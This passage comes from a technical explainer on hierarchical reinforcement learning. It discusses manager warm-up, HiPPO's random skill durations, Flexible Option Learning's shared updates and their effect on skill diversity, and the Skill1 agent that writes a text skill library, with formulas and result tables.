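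The earlier junction example shows why the warm-up period is important. Suppose the goal is on the left in half the tasks and on the right in the other half, with no sign showing which. Skill 1 goes left 90% of the time, and skill 2 goes right 90% of the time. The table gives the size of skill 2's expected update, weighted by how often the manager uses that skill.

| Manager | Pull to the left when the goal is on the left | Pull to the right when the goal is on the right |
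|---|---|---|
| New, uses both skills equally | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| After warm-up, picks the better skill 98% of the time | 0.0018 | 0.0882 |

With a new manager, skill 2 is trained to go left as much as right, so the updates cancel out. After the warm-up, the manager mostly uses skill 2 in tasks that suit it, and the skill becomes more specialised. Identical skills must still diverge by chance before this can happen.

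The HiPPO paper tested this schedule on its own tasks, changing the environment every 60 rounds of training and training only the manager for the first 20, and found no benefit. But the tasks varied in things the robot's skills could sense, such as the height of the next wall or the direction of nearby objects. One skill may therefore have been enough, so this was not a strong test of the idea.

Klissarov and Precup provide weaker but more encouraging evidence. They trained a four-legged robot to walk forward, then added walls about a quarter of the way through training. In one example, the agent used one skill to go forward and another to get round the walls. Across their tests on simulated robots, long-lasting skills appeared mainly after the task changed. They suggest that a series of tasks may help agents discover skills, but they did not compare this with training on a single task for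 the same length of time.

The approach also needs tasks that a new manager can sometimes solve. If the manager never earns a reward, the warm-up can't match skills to tasks.

### Sharing out practice

HiPPO replaces the learned stopping rule with random durations. Each time the manager picks a skill, the algorithm draws a length between 5 and 15 steps and gives both levels the number of steps remaining. Every skill therefore gets about 10 steps of practice per choice, and termination collapse cannot occur. A weak skill can still lose practice if the manager stops choosing it.

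The table shows average scores in a task where robots collected apples for +1 and hit bombs for −1.

| Robot | Single-level agent | HiPPO, always 10 steps | HiPPO, 5 to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake-like | 2.72 | 4.38 | 5.11 |
| Four-legged | 2.25 | 3.84 | 3.22 |

Random skill durations helped one robot and hurt the other. When the researchers changed the robots' mass, friction or other physical properties without further training, agents with random durations kept more of their original score in six of eight comparisons. Random durations may have prepared them to switch skills in a wider range of situations.

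Evidence that HiPPO prevents collapse is limited. The HiPPO paper compares how likely each action was, after ten rounds of training, under the skill that took it and under the other skills. The probability was 0.31 to 0.44 under the skill that took the action and 0.09 to 0.13 under the most similar alternative. The skills were distinct at this early stage, even when they started from random settings. This check does not show whether they stayed distinct later, and the method does not reward them for doing so.

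**Learning from another skill's experience.** Flexible Option Learning, Klissarov and Precup's method of updating several skills at once, weights each skill's update by how likely that skill was to run. If skill $\omega'$ was running when the agent arrived in state $s$, the chance that skill $\omega$ runs next is

$$p(\omega \mid s,\omega') = \big(1-\beta_{\omega'}(s)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[\omega=\omega'] + \beta_{\omega'}(s)\,\pi_\Omega(\omega \mid s)$$

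where $\mathbb{1}[\omega=\omega']$ is 1 if the two skills are the same and 0 otherwise. After the agent takes action $a$, the update to the skills' policies is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\sum_\omega p(\omega \mid s,\omega')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\,Q_U(s,\omega,a)$$

Suppose skill 1 has been running and has a 50% chance of stopping. If it stops, the manager picks skill 2 30% of the time. Skill 2 therefore gets 15% of a full update (half of 30%), even if skill 1 takes the action.

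Klissarov and Precup expect sharing updates across skills to weaken the loop in which a favoured skill improves and becomes more favoured still, but it does so only partly. Suppose the manager makes 10,000 fresh choices in some state and picks skill 2 in 1% of them. Normally skill 2 would get 100 full updates. With sharing, it gets 10,000 updates at 1% strength, which add up to the same total. However, skill 2 now also learns from what happened when the manager picked skill 1, so its progress depends less on luck in its own few trials.

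In a task where a two-legged robot learned first to stand and then to walk, the method scored well above a version of option-critic that updates one skill at a time:

| Number of skills | One skill updated at a time | Shared updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 617 |
| 4 | 238 | 574 |
| 8 | 212 | 535 |

### Do shared updates make skills more alike?

In principle, training every skill on every action can keep identical skills identical. Such skills usually separate because each learns from different random experience. If two of them are equally likely to run and both learn from every action, they receive the same update each time, not just on average, so the noise that would have separated them affects both equally.

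The printed formula also contains a pull towards imitation. Suppose going left and going right both have a value of $Q$, skill 1 goes left 90% of the time, and skill 2 goes left 10% of the time. If skill 2 learns from its own actions, its average update is zero, as it should be when neither action is better. If it learns from skill 1's actions, the average update to its preference for left is proportional to

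$$0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.8$$

Skill 2 therefore moves towards skill 1's behaviour even though that behaviour is no better. In general, when all actions have the same positive value, this update reduces the KL divergence between the two skills. Using advantages instead of values removes this effect in the example, because every advantage is zero, but it does not remove the more basic tendency of skills to learn the same actions when they learn from the same successes.

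Klissarov and Precup anticipated a loss of diversity and added a setting for how often the algorithm updates all the skills rather than just one. They measured the skills' average divergence from their mixture. In Four Rooms, where each skill has its own table, always updating all the skills made them clearly more alike than in option-critic, while doing so only some of the time kept them more distinct. The best-performing agent updated all the skills 30% of the time.

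Some of that lost difference between skills may have had little value. In the option-critic example shown, the manager almost always used one skill, and the other skill's moves made little sense. With shared updates, both skills made sensible moves and the manager used them more evenly.

In Mountain Car, by contrast, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, more sharing generally improved performance and had no clear effect on diversity. For the larger robot tasks, the paper reports how long skills lasted and gives examples of what they did, which are less informative about how similar the skills were. Klissarov and Precup acknowledge that some runs still ended with degenerate skills. In Romio and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, which used the same learner, one skill still accounted for up to 83% of use.

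### Skills written by a language model

Language models offer a different source of skills. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, train an agent that writes its own skills as text. Each skill consists of a strategy and a description of when to use it. One language model does the work of both the manager and the skills:

1. It writes a search query for the current task, and a separate, fixed network retrieves the closest matches from a library.
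2. It ranks these candidates and uses the top one as guidance while it acts.
3. It writes a new skill based on what happened. The skill enters the library only if the agent completed the task.

The library starts empty and holds up to 5,000 skills. When it is full, the algorithm removes skills that are rarely used or rarely lead to success. A written skill doesn't get worse if the agent stops using it, so a lack of practice does less harm here than in option-critic. But the agent can still ignore most of the library or fill it with near-copies.

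The only external reward is 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Shi and colleagues derive two further signals from it. For each skill $s$, they keep a running average of recent results:

$$U(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s) + \alpha\,r$$

This update applies to every skill the search retrieved, not only the one the agent used. The agent earns a reward for ranking candidates in the order of these averages. For writing a new skill, it earns

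$$r - \max_s U(s)$$

where the maximum is over the retrieved skills. If the best of them has an average of 0.9, a success earns only 0.1. If the best has an average of 0.3, a success earns 0.7. The agent therefore gains more from writing skills for tasks that the library handles badly.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the full agent succeeded 97.5% of the time. Without the two extra signals, it succeeded 90.2% of the time, about the same as the best comparison method without a skill library (90.8%). Removing the library reduced success to 80.9%.

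The signals also seem to have broadened the agent's use of its library. Shi and colleagues report that the agent trained with them used nearly twice as many skills frequently as a version trained without them, and that these skills covered a wider range of strategies. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of each library, and such maps can distort distances. A more convincing test would measure the effective number of skills used and check whether replacing one frequently used skill with another changes the result.

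It is also unclear how much the reward for writing skills encourages variety. Shi and colleagues argue that a skill similar to existing ones earns little, but the formula starts from whether the agent succeeded and subtracts a term for how well the retrieved skills had done before, without comparing the skills' texts. The training algorithm then compares 16 attempts at the same task. If they all retrieve the same candidates, the subtracted term is the same for every attempt and cancels out. The signal can therefore favour new strategies only when the attempts retrieve different skills.

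The language model also gives this agent an advantage that the agents in Four Rooms lack. Before any training, the agent completes 14.8% of the ALFWorld tasks, so it does not have to rely on random moves to find its first reward. The rewards are still sparse, but they arrive often enough to compare strategies from the start. Skill1 is therefore a promising way to keep more skills in use, but its results are only weak evidence about whether its signals would work for an agent that almost never succeeds.
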